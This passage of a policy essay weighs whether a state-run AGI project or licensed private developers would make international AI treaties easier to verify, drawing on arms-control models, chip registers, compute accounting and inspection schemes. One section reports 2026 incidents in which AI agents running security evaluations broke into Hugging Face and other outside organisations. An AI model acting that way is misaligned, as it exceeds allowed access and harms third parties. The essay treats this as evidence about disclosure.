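Many defenders of private AI development would not support the statute. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes both outright nationalisation and government equity stakes, and prefers generally applicable regulations. His reasons concern competition, innovation and free speech, and he does not discuss treaties. But requiring companies to get permission before each large training run would let officials make decisions he wants to leave to markets. Binding private developers by treaty would require the government to regulate AI companies far more tightly than most opponents of nationalisation would like.

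### Designs that separate the promise from the ownership

Licensing private firms is the simplest way for a state to meet its treaty obligations without owning them, and it is the closest to current practice. Other proposals change who trains the largest models or who holds shares in the firms.

One idea is a single project that would do almost nothing except pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, and safety assessment of the resulting models. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products and sell access. The aim is to stop Western developers racing each other without giving one organisation a monopoly over AI services. A treaty partner would benefit too, because only one organisation could lawfully increase the scale of pre-training. But developers now gain a lot of capability from reinforcement learning, which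 comes after pre-training. If the companies could do that at any scale, a limit on the project would not cover much of the progress it was supposed to control.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) instead proposes that states sign the agreement and oversee the project while companies build the AGI. Its "Intelsat for AGI" is based on Intelsat, an international satellite consortium whose member countries had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. The organisation would contract development out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Members could train models above 10^27 operations only with the organisation's approval, and under oversight to verify that the models could not meaningfully automate AI research. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries,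 and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches.

The proposal is a rough work in progress, but its voting shares show how China might see it. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and the other founders, all American allies, would hold 15%. China could join only as a non-founding member. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have alone. Major decisions would need two thirds, and the founders together would hold 67%, so China could not block anything they agreed on, even with the votes of every other member. The original Intelsat had a similar problem. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a rival system called Intersputnik (Bostrom, 2025, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*).

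Bostrom would rather keep AGI development in ordinary corporations and let the whole world buy shares. In his main example, a single listed American company absorbs its competitors. Foreign governments could invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country, and shares with more votes could be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The American government could block a product or halt development until the company met safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, which would place some of its data centres abroad to make seizure harder.

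He argues that this model should be as compatible with arms control agreements as a government-run project would be. He also expects rivals to keep their own AGI programs, so any benefit would be marginal. A government that owned a fifth of the leading company might feel a little less need to race it, and the shares would give the government a vote and some information about the company.

One of his safeguards could be more useful for a treaty than the shares. He suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys for sending regular signals to the company's data centres, which would shut down if too few signals arrived. He intends this to deter Washington from confiscating the company, but treaty parties could also use it to stop a company that trained past an agreed limit. American officials would probably see that as a foreign veto over a strategic industry. They already screen foreign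 investment and can block a purchase on security grounds, so even the Chinese shareholding is hard to imagine at the moment.

Bostrom also argues that under any regime built on rules for private firms, officials could not write regulations fast enough to keep up if AI capabilities improved very quickly. He suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or government representatives inside the company. Representatives with the power to stop a run would not have to wait for a new rule.

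### Whether private firms reveal more

Supporters of private development sometimes add that companies are easier for outsiders to observe. They publish research, seek investors and face lawsuits, and unhappy employees talk to journalists. In its 2024 comparison of one project with several, Forethought argued that competitors have both the expertise to spot malpractice in each other's systems and an incentive to expose it. A single project would have no domestic competitors to do this.

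How much a company reveals in public filings, which rival states can also read, depends partly on its legal form. Bostrom notes that a stock market listing brings disclosure requirements and whistleblower provisions, and that AI companies may prefer to stay private partly because disclosure could give sensitive information to competitors.

The AI break-ins of 2026 are the best recent test. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the account OpenAI published in August, the company did not conclude until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. An independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic announced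 on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

Within about six weeks of the Hugging Face attack, anyone, including Chinese officials, could read in these disclosures how it happened and roughly how many agents took part. A classified program would be unlikely to publish a comparable account of its own failure. The victim was also a private company that could speak freely, and it disclosed the attack before the developer knew of its own responsibility.

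They also show how much depends on the companies' knowledge and goodwill. For about a week, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done, so a government that relied on OpenAI for information could not have known sooner. The public heard of Anthropic's incidents up to three months after they happened. OpenAI delayed telling the Australian government about the breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. China could hardly expect a faster warning than Australia, a close American ally, received.

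A treaty could improve on this without changing who owns the developers. Companies could have a legal duty to report such incidents to their government within a fixed number of hours, and the government would have to pass the reports on through a channel like the one Washington and Beijing announced in September. If the treaty also borrowed the liability rule from space law, the American government would owe Australia compensation for the damage, so officials would have a strong reason to make sure OpenAI reported promptly.

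Disclosures about break-ins are weaker evidence on whether a company would reveal a forbidden training run, because a secret run has no victim who may notice and complain. The company's own staff are the most likely to reveal one. An engineer who told a journalist about an undeclared run at a private company would risk her job and a lawsuit, whereas in a classified state project she could go to prison. A licensing law could protect employees who report a run to the regulator, and the treaty could oblige the regulator to tell the other side.

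## The case that a state project makes agreements harder

People who think a state project would make agreements harder give two reasons. First, a government that moves its best AI work into its own facilities may put it next to other things it wants to hide, and may then let inspectors see less. Second, a rival that watches a government build such a project may conclude that the government wants to win a race and would not honour a limit. The research behind the first reason is mostly about weapons and does not cover nationalised AI labs, so its conclusions may not apply to them.

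### Why states refuse inspections

Two states could often avoid the expense of an arms race by agreeing in advance to the outcome it would produce, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think states refuse the necessary inspections because these would reveal more than whether they are complying. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other would cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman point out that an honest state could dispel this fear by allowing inspections.

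In their model, one state might secretly build weapons while another watches for cheating. Call them the builder and the watcher. The watcher has some chance of catching a violation using only satellites and spies. The builder can raise that chance by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors may bring home information that would help the watcher in a war or an arms race. A deal has to meet two requirements at once:

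- **Transparency.** The chance of detection must be high enough that cheating does not pay.
- **Security.** The inspectors must not learn so much that the watcher would gain by breaking the deal and using the information.

An agreement needs enough inspection to show the other state that the builder is complying, but not so much that it endangers the builder's security. The other state needs more inspection if the builder could finish a forbidden weapon quickly, or if the weapon would greatly change the balance of power. The builder can accept less if inspectors would see more of its other secrets. When the other state needs more inspection than the builder can accept, no arrangement satisfies both.

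A simplified example with invented numbers shows how ownership could matter. Suppose a treaty caps the size of training runs. A builder that secretly exceeds the cap gains 30 points if it goes undetected and loses 20 points in treaty benefits if it is caught. Once the chance of detection reaches 60%, the builder expects no gain from cheating, because a 60% chance of losing 20 points cancels out a 40% chance of gaining 30. Satellites and spies have only a 30% chance of detecting the run, so the treaty also needs inspections.

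The treaty is worth 12 points to the watcher, who would break it to exploit information from inspections only if that information were worth more. Without inspections, the chance of detecting cheating is 30%. At a private company's data centre, every ten percentage points that inspections add also give the watcher 2 points' worth of militarily useful information, so the watcher would break the treaty only above 90% detection. Deterring cheating takes at least 60%, so any arrangement between 60% and 90% would work. In a state project that shares its buildings with military systems, every ten percentage points might give away 5 points' worth of information. The safe maximum would then be 54%, which is too low to deter cheating.

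| Case | Detection without inspections | Detection needed | Safe maximum | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data centre | 30% | 60% | 90% | Yes |
| State project beside military systems | 30% | 60% | 54% | No |
| Same project, easier to watch from outside | 50% | 60% | 74% | Yes |
| Same visible project, with cheating worth 50 points | 50% | 71% | 74% | Barely |

If satellites and spies could watch the state project more closely, inspectors would have less to find, and a deal would become possible again. But a larger reward for cheating would offset most of that gain.

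Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed only whether the builder was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watcher would learn of a violation at once, so it would be no worse off than if it had never signed. This partly answers Aschenbrenner's objection that a safety treaty would make a sudden breakout too easy. In the model, a fast and decisive technology rules out a deal only when inspections also reveal secrets. But nobody can monitor AI development perfectly, and a government that had pooled its chips in one project might finish a forbidden training run before anyone reacted.

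### What sits next to the chips

Coe and Vaynman tested their model on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars and the Cold War superpowers. Iraq shows the problem most clearly. It had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and it still obstructed inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspecting either could have shown the United States, which was encouraging attempts to overthrow him, how to reach him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

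A government with its own AGI project could be in a similar position if the project's staff or computers also served the country's intelligence agencies. It might comply with the treaty and still have good reasons to turn inspectors away. Iraq is an extreme case, though, since few governments have to worry that the inspectors' home country is plotting a coup.

In the early 1930s, Britain did not want inspections to reveal that some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low. A government whose AGI project had fallen behind might resist inspections for the same reason. A company would also want to hide such a weakness, but its government could overrule it.

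Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer in a country where civilian firms own the relevant sites and a free press already reports much of what inspectors might learn. They expect inspections to be riskier where the military owns the sites and the government controls the press. Nationalising AI labs would move both the United States and China closer to the riskier case, and China's government already controls the press.

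But state ownership of a facility does not reliably show whether there are secrets nearby. Iran's reactors and centrifuge plants belong to the state, yet Iran accepted comprehensive monitoring of them in its 2015 nuclear deal. By Coe and Vaynman's account, the deal left Iran's military bases alone. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time. It later realised it could not accept the same inspections of its own weapons industry, much of which was private.

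The two superpowers eventually found a narrower method of inspection for the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles. Inspectors had access to one production site, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing how the permitted missiles worked. An AI treaty would need something similar, such as a device that reported the size of a training run and nothing about the model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI systems could examine code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was complying, but calls the idea speculative.

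*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that small satellites and AI can make an agreement easier to check but also make espionage more effective. Neutral inspectors could in principle report on compliance and keep everything else secret, but both sides would have to trust them. The CIA reportedly penetrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq, and a Chinese or American project director would probably know that.

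### Telling military AI from civilian AI

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two properties to explain why some technologies are harder to limit than others. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology are likely to learn about other things as well.

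Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 military technologies by these properties and compared the results with the history of arms control. The combinations give four categories:

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles from the 1970s | Possible if inspections are limited or states rely on their own intelligence, as with warships |
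| **Hard to tell apart** | Possible with intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities, as with nuclear material | "Dead zone", where agreements almost always fail, as with cyber weapons and drones |

They place AI as a whole in the dead zone. Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones from the outside, and checking what a system does would require access to its inner workings, which governments will not want to give. They do not distinguish private AI from a state project.

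Private AI fits the dead zone fairly well. A company can sell the same model to a bank and a defence ministry, and inspectors who examined it closely might learn about both customers. But much of what they learned would be commercial. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments care most about protecting military secrets and somewhat less about economic ones, so private AI may be a milder case than a technology mostly in military hands.

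A state project could belong in almost any of the four categories, depending on its design. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies the same two properties to a superintelligence project, meaning one to build AI that vastly exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Katzke and Futerman expect such a project to need the very largest data centres, which would look different from most civilian AI development. Nobody else would use its product until it succeeded, so it would have little connection to the rest of the economy. This would put it in the category with the best prospects. They add that a government could protect most of its secrets by keeping the project's training computers away from those that run AI for the military. Like Belfield's licensing scheme, their argument assumes that frontier training will stay large and concentrated.

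I think Katzke and Futerman describe an easier project than the one most governments would want. With no other frontier developer in the country, a national AGI project would probably supply both the armed forces and civilian industry as it went along. Outsiders would struggle to separate its military and civilian work, and inspectors would be close to military secrets. This would put the project in the same dead zone as private developers, with more at stake.

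Governments can sometimes move a technology out of the dead zone, or another difficult category, by separating its uses. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. It demanded inspections of both missile and space-launch sites because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. American officials could tell them apart in satellite images and stopped demanding inspections, which made that decade's strategic arms agreements easier to reach. A government that wanted an AI agreement could likewise use separate sites for its military systems, its commercial services and training at the scale the agreement would forbid, though it would lose some of the efficiency that made a single project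 attractive.

The wording of the limit also matters. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, military and civilian, so that nobody would have had to tell a tractor factory from a tank factory. That would have done enormous harm to the civilian economy. A cap on the largest training runs uses the same idea with less harm, because it would leave most AI products alone. Inspectors would need to know the size of a run but not its purpose. Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism about AI therefore applies more strongly to limits on military uses than to a compute threshold. Inspectors checking a threshold could still see secrets they were not looking for, so it would still matter how much the project served the military.

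### What a rival would conclude

The worry about trust starts with the reasons governments give for wanting a project. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the two main assumptions behind the case for a US race to superintelligence, which are that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They argue that these assumptions make the race self-defeating. A rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack it. Progress fast enough to produce a decisive advantage would leave little time to make sure people could control the system. If people could control it, the few in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

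Katzke and Futerman describe the states' incentives as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to anything else but would rather race than hold back alone. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Suppose a state thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will hold back. The state's expected payoff is 10*p* if it holds back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) if it races, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. A treaty with quite imperfect verification could provide that much confidence.

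The result depends heavily on the prize for racing alone. If it were worth 9 points instead of 2, a state would need to think its rival was at least 50% likely to hold back before holding back itself. At 10 points or more, racing would always be better, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. Someone who thinks the winner could control superintelligence will value the prize much more highly than Katzke and Futerman do.

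A government that created a national project to beat its rival would give the rival a reason to lower its estimate of *p*. If officials defended the budget by promising a decisive advantage, they would also encourage the rival to think the prize was large. A race between private companies creates some of the same suspicion, but the companies can plausibly say that they want customers.

In a Forethought note on a single Western project, Davidson and Hadshar expect that centralising American development would prompt China to speed up and try harder to steal models. China might also merge its own labs, and it might try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. Davidson and Hadshar offer no evidence about how Chinese officials would react, and they acknowledge that China may not have enough compute to speed up much.

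If China did merge its labs, each government would have a counterpart with similar powers, as supporters of national projects want. But the two sides would have less time to negotiate before one of them reached a dangerous capability, and each would have just spent a lot of money and political capital trying to win. The officials advising on any treaty would also include employees of a new agency whose careers depended on its survival.

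The size of the American lead is another difficulty. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, some arms control rests partly on both sides accepting that they are roughly equal and equally vulnerable, and a race for a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis. Vaynman and Volpe observe that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it catches up with the United States. If pooling chips in one project increased the American lead, Beijing might see a freeze as locking in its inferiority. If China responded by closing the gap, a freeze might become easier to negotiate, but both sides would then be closer to the technology the freeze was meant to prevent.

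### Sabotage and the demand for inspections

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They imagine the government sending AI chips to a desert compound and announcing that it wants a strategic monopoly. They point out that satellites could see the site and missiles could reach it, and they do not believe China would wait for the United States to finish.

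*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals would sabotage any national project that sought dominance in AI. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Spies could tamper with training data, hackers could damage cooling systems or degrade a training run without anyone noticing, and as a last resort a state could bomb the data centre. Because each government would expect this, the paper argues, none would openly attempt dominance. It also argues that states would abandon a voluntary moratorium without verification and the threat of force.

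This theory is more hopeful for bargaining than the paper's opposition to a Manhattan Project suggests. The paper points out that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections, and that rivals would have reason to accept them to protect harmless data centres. A government with a single, expensive and vulnerable project might be especially willing to prove that it was staying within agreed limits, because it would have more to fear from any one attack than private firms with data centres scattered across the country.

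However, the same threat could make inspections more dangerous. An inspector who learned how a project cooled its chips or protected its training data would also learn how to sabotage it. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this lowers the safe maximum. The size of the drop depends on how much rivals can already learn by spying. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that spying on most AI companies takes little more than an unknown flaw in Slack, the office messaging service, or in an iPhone. If that is true, a foreign intelligence service would learn little new from inspections of a private lab, but much more from inspections of a state project that had secured itself against spies.

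Stronger security would also make it harder for a rival to check compliance without inspectors. Poor security at private labs lets foreign governments see roughly what the labs are doing. A well-guarded state project would deny them some of that information when a treaty made it most useful, so the government would have to offer more formal access to make up for it.

### Replies

One reply is that the signal a national project sends depends on how the government presents it. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) proposes that the United States copy the Apollo program instead of the Manhattan Project. Each cost about 0.4% of American economic output a year, but Apollo was public and civilian. The AI project would have practical civilian goals, such as better healthcare and education, and would be accompanied by diplomacy to avoid a dangerous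 escalation with China. But Chessen and Martell also want it to secure American leadership, so Chinese officials might doubt that its purpose was entirely peaceful.

Rivals have distrusted civilian projects before. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Shuttle belonged to a civilian agency, but a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also disable one. The Americans refused and could not find a good way to let the Soviets check that the Shuttle was harmless. An openly run AGI project would face the same suspicion, since a model that finds software flaws to fix them can also help an attacker exploit them.

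Still, a race between two state programs does not rule out every agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, while they were openly competing for prestige in the race to the Moon. It banned nuclear weapons in orbit, and American officials accepted it without inspections because they thought they could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon using their own intelligence. But neither government had to give up the Moon to sign, and a treaty that stopped a national AGI project short of AGI would require a much larger concession.

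Supporters of a national project can also reply that a visible project is easier to bargain over than a hidden race among firms. Katzke and Futerman expect that a superintelligence project would need data centres so large that it would be extremely hard to keep secret, and that satellites could monitor their construction without revealing anything adversaries did not already know. The visibility to satellites that Hendrycks and colleagues count as a weakness would then help in negotiations. A government could offer to delay a particular building or leave it half empty, and its rival could see whether it did. With several firms, officials on both sides would first have to work out which company was closest to the limit.

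This reply is stronger when a rival already knows that a race is under way than when the project itself starts the race. Private data centres are also visible from space, so a state project helps only to the extent that it is larger, easier to identify or less mixed up with ordinary commercial computing.

Another reply is that a rival may assume the state controls the labs whatever the legal arrangements. Washington already treats Tencent and Alibaba as Chinese military companies, and Bessent describes American labs as a national shield, which gives Chinese officials little reason to regard them as ordinary businesses. If Beijing already thinks OpenAI works for the American state, it would learn less about American intentions from nationalisation than Davidson and Hadshar fear. But nationalisation would require new money and probably new laws, so Chinese officials could reasonably take it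 more seriously than a speech or a Pentagon contract.

Even if China regarded a private American lab as an arm of the state, Chinese inspectors would learn little about American forces there if the lab did no military work. If the government then took over the lab and moved its intelligence analysts in, the same inspectors would learn far more, and American officials would have a much stronger reason to keep them out.

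## Whether one developer is easier to monitor than many

Inspectors who got inside a state project would still have to work out whether it was keeping the agreement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide that job into four questions:

1. Did the developer train and run its models in the way it declared?
2. Do those models, and the data and code behind them, obey the agreed rules?
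3. Are the declared chips also doing work that nobody declared?
4. Does anyone hold a large stock of chips that nobody declared?

A state that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever of the four questions monitors answered worst, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest part. Having one developer instead of many would therefore make monitoring much easier only if it helped monitors answer the hardest question, which is probably the last. Baker and colleagues leave out small users and consider only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. Their working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been formally reviewed when it appeared.

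### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend detecting secret AI work by tracking chips rather than looking for large data centres, because developers are getting better at training one model across several distant sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each might do the work of one site with 100,000. Even if that cost 30% more, a government could afford it. A site with 5,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip that researchers commonly use as a unit of comparison) needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Some 500 data centres around the world, most of which do no AI work, already have more than 10 megawatts.

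Chips are easier to track because their supply chain is narrow, which Belfield's licensing scheme also relies on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, that the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, and that two or three companies dominate the special memory they use. Monitors at those factories could record each new chip and follow it to the data centre that installs it. China's growing domestic chip industry would need its own monitors.

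Chips that companies have already sold are harder to monitor. There were millions of them by 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where they were. The draft agreement would create one. Within 120 days, each state would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a declared facility. The state would then give an international technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body had certified their destruction, so a state could not remove chips from the register just by reporting them broken.

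How easily a rival could check this from outside depends on the size of the cluster. By the draft's estimates, intelligence services could easily find 100,000 chips in one place and could probably find 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find 1,000, and finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. To find clusters as small as 16 chips, each state would have to search its own territory, using sales records, reporting laws and interviews with the technicians who install chips. International inspectors would oversee the search, but they would depend heavily on the local police wanting it to succeed.

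Scher and Thiergart described two ways to keep track of chips that have been found. Inspectors can visit, check a random sample of serial numbers and install cameras to make sure no chips leave. This works with today's technology, but the host has to let foreigners in. Chips could instead report their own location. Servers in known places would send each chip a signal and estimate its distance from how long it took to reply. No inspector would need to enter the building, but each chip would have to protect a secret key that proved its identity, since anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart doubted that current chips could resist a determined government and expected secure versions to take at least two years.

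### Learning what the chips are doing

Training a model and answering customers' questions both consist of simple arithmetic, so a monitor cannot tell them apart just by seeing that a chip is busy. The general approach is *compute accounting*, in which the monitor calculates how many operations the declared chips could have performed, subtracts the work it has verified, and checks whether enough remains for a forbidden training run.

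Subtracting the computation a developer declares from the computation its chips performed is an inexact test for undeclared training. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a developer that honestly declares a run of 10^25 operations may have used 1.5 × 10^25. The difference is five times the 10^24 limit that the draft agreement places on a new training run. A monitor might miss a violation by accepting the excess as ordinary repetition, or accuse an honest developer by rejecting that explanation.

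There are several ways to verify the declared work:

- **Re-running samples.** The developer keeps its data, code and intermediate versions of the model. The monitor repeats randomly chosen segments of the run and checks that the results match. This would happen in a data centre that both sides trusted to reveal only whether the declaration was true. Scher and Thiergart thought it would take one to five years to develop.
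- **Slowing the connections.** Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, whereas a small group can answer text questions almost on its own. Inspectors could limit groups of, say, 128 chips to slow links with the outside and use cameras to check that nobody rewired them. This needs no access to code, and Scher and Thiergart rated it achievable in under a year. It could interfere with permitted services that handle images or video, and better methods of distributed training might defeat it.
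- **Recording a power signature.** An inspector reads the code once while the chips do an approved job and records how much electricity they draw. Afterwards the inspector watches only the power meter and asks to see the code again if the pattern changes.

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers, each of which could in principle detect every kind of violation. The third column below gives their 2025 assessment, and the last column adds what would probably change if a country had only one frontier developer.

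| Layer | How it works | Ready in 2025? | Effect of having one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep signed records of the work they run | No. Existing features are probably open to tampering | Small, since the chips would be the same |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined sample the data passing between chips | No. The strongest versions need new hardware | Fewer network designs to study |
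| Physical sensors | Meters record power use and other signs of activity, for comparison with the declared work | No. Technical problems remain | Fewer kinds of work to model |
| Whistleblower programs | Protected channels let staff report violations | Yes, but with uncertain effectiveness | Fewer outsiders who know anything |
| Staff interviews | Monitors question people and look for inconsistencies | Yes, but with uncertain effectiveness | One staff list, and one employer preparing the answers |
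| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and interception | Yes, but with uncertain effectiveness | Fewer targets, probably better guarded |

The three technical layers were the least ready. Security features have a poor record even on ordinary computers. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break one of Intel's in 2020. If existing AI chips had unfixable flaws, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In November 2025 the draft agreement reported no significant recent progress on chips that could enforce rules by themselves and estimated that they were two to five years away, so late 2027 at the earliest. Adding secure devices to existing chips might take only one or two years if somebody already knew where the chips were.

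This timing matters for the choice between a state project and private firms. Scher and Thiergart stress that access can substitute for technology, so a government that lets inspectors read code and walk through its data centres can have a verified agreement without waiting for new hardware. A government that keeps them out has to rely on the methods furthest from ready. The draft agreement would let sensitive facilities have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, and a state project would be an obvious candidate. But the operator would have to switch off the chips if the technical body could not verify what a facility was doing, so a state project that insisted on secrecy before the technology was ready could be shut down under the agreement.

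Private developers can also more easily help test the technology. The UK's AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on private computing. The tests used chip features meant to stop either side from seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic participated willingly, so the pilot did not show that the method would work against a state that was trying to cheat. It did give engineers some practice, and a classified project would probably be slower to offer its models for similar experiments.

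### Twenty sites or four

Suppose a country declares 20 large data centres, one of which is breaking the rules, and a treaty gives foreign inspectors five visits in each round. If the inspectors choose sites at random, they have a 25% chance of visiting the one breaking the rules in any round. The chance of missing it four times in a row is 0.75^4, or about 32%, so over four independent rounds they have about a 68% chance of finding it. They would need 11 rounds to pass 95%.

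These figures are the same whether five companies own four sites each or one ministry owns all 20. If the country moved the work to four sites, the inspectors could visit all four in every round and have one visit left over.

This assumes that inspectors always recognise a violation when they visit the site where it occurs. The table shows the results if they recognise it only half the time, with one visit to each site in the four-site case.

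| Declared sites | Visit reveals the violation | Found in one round | Found within four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Always | 25% | 68% |
| 20 | Half the time | 12.5% | 41% |
| 4 | Always | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | Half the time | 50% | 94% |

Spreading a forbidden run across several declared sites would not necessarily help a cheater. If the run occupied four of the 20 sites, inspectors would have about a 72% chance of visiting at least one of them in a single round. But each site would do only a quarter of the work, so the evidence there would be weaker.

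Fewer sites would help even more with continuous monitoring, which an agreement would probably need because a forbidden run could start and finish between visits. If two inspectors lived near each site, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at commercial power plants, 20 sites would need 40 people and four would need eight. Fewer sites would also mean fewer cameras, network taps and negotiations over what each device may record.

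Scher and Thiergart take the same view of ownership, arguing that centralising chips helps verification mainly because of where the chips are. They point out that cloud companies already keep chips in a few places and sell access to many customers. The draft agreement uses this model. Large data centres could stay where they were under private ownership, and the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. The technical body could demand further consolidation if a country had too many sites to monitor. The draft suggests that the US government might use its power to take private property for public purposes, as long as it paid compensation.

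A national project might still lead to fewer sites, because competing firms each build their own data centres and train similar models, and a government that merged them could stop some of the duplication. But the government would not have to close any data centres, and if it were trying to win a race, it would want to use every chip it had. Electricity supplies would also limit how much computing it could put in one place.

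One drawback of concentration is that it would make the sudden breakout Aschenbrenner fears easier. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a project with a million chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations within about three days of expelling the inspectors. According to the draft agreement, consolidation should also help counter a breakout, because a few large sites are easier to disable than many small ones.

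### Chips that nobody declared

None of those visits would help with chips missing from the register. Suppose a country's declaration leaves out 100,000 H100 chips. Each can perform at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in the number format that the draft agreement uses to compare chips, but training runs achieve only part of that. At an effective 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, the missing chips would together perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

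The same chips would finish a training run at the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 in about seven hours, and just 1,000 missing chips could do it in 29 days. According to the draft, it is uncertain whether anyone could find a group of missing chips that size. A lower limit protects better against dangerous training only if the chip register is correspondingly more complete.

Missing chips become a bigger problem each year as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, about 11,000 missing chips could train a model that would take 100,000 today. The draft agreement would therefore restrict research on more efficient training as well as the training itself.

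Nvidia shipped nearly four million data centre chips in 2023, according to an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite. A register that covered 97.5% of them could still have missed a stock of about 100,000.

Whether state ownership would shrink this gap depends on why the chips are missing. Some may be missing because of poor records, since companies resell chips, go bankrupt, rent space in other firms' buildings and buy through intermediaries. State ownership would probably shrink this part of the gap. A state that took over the large AI firms could order a single inventory and move the chips it found into a few places, and it would have no reason to keep one company's purchasing plans secret from another.

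A national AGI project would not remove the need to monitor other chip owners, because it would do only the country's most advanced development. Banks, universities, hospitals and cloud companies would still want chips to run ordinary AI services, and enough of these chips, connected together, could train a forbidden model. A register of chips would therefore have to cover the whole economy, and a rival country would still depend on the government's ability to regulate private owners.

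Other chips may be missing because the state is hiding them, and state ownership could easily increase the number missing. When one company sells chips to another, both keep records, and so may a bank, an insurer and a customs office. A foreign monitor can compare these records. If the same government owned the chip factory, the transport and the data centre, all the records would come from one source. Outside records of American developers' chips are still good, since a factory in Taiwan makes most of them. Outside records are worse for chips in China, which is building a domestic supply chain partly to avoid depending on foreigners.

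Beijing may not know exactly how many smuggled chips Chinese companies have. It would find out if it merged those companies into a state project, but an accurate declaration of its chips would then reveal how successfully the country had evaded American export controls. The government could offer a private firm an amnesty for reporting its smuggled chips, but a state project would have to admit to holding them itself.

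Whether a state project would reassure the United States depends on what it suspects. It might welcome one if it mainly worried that Beijing had lost track of what its companies owned, but the project would offer little reassurance if it thought Beijing was deliberately concealing chips. Scher and Thiergart design their methods for the second case. They assume that governments are heavily involved in AI development and might spend billions of dollars getting around an agreement. They expect private developers facing domestic regulators to be less capable of evasion, generally more law-abiding and more likely to have whistleblowers. Most of that advantage for monitoring would disappear if a government secretly helped a private firm.

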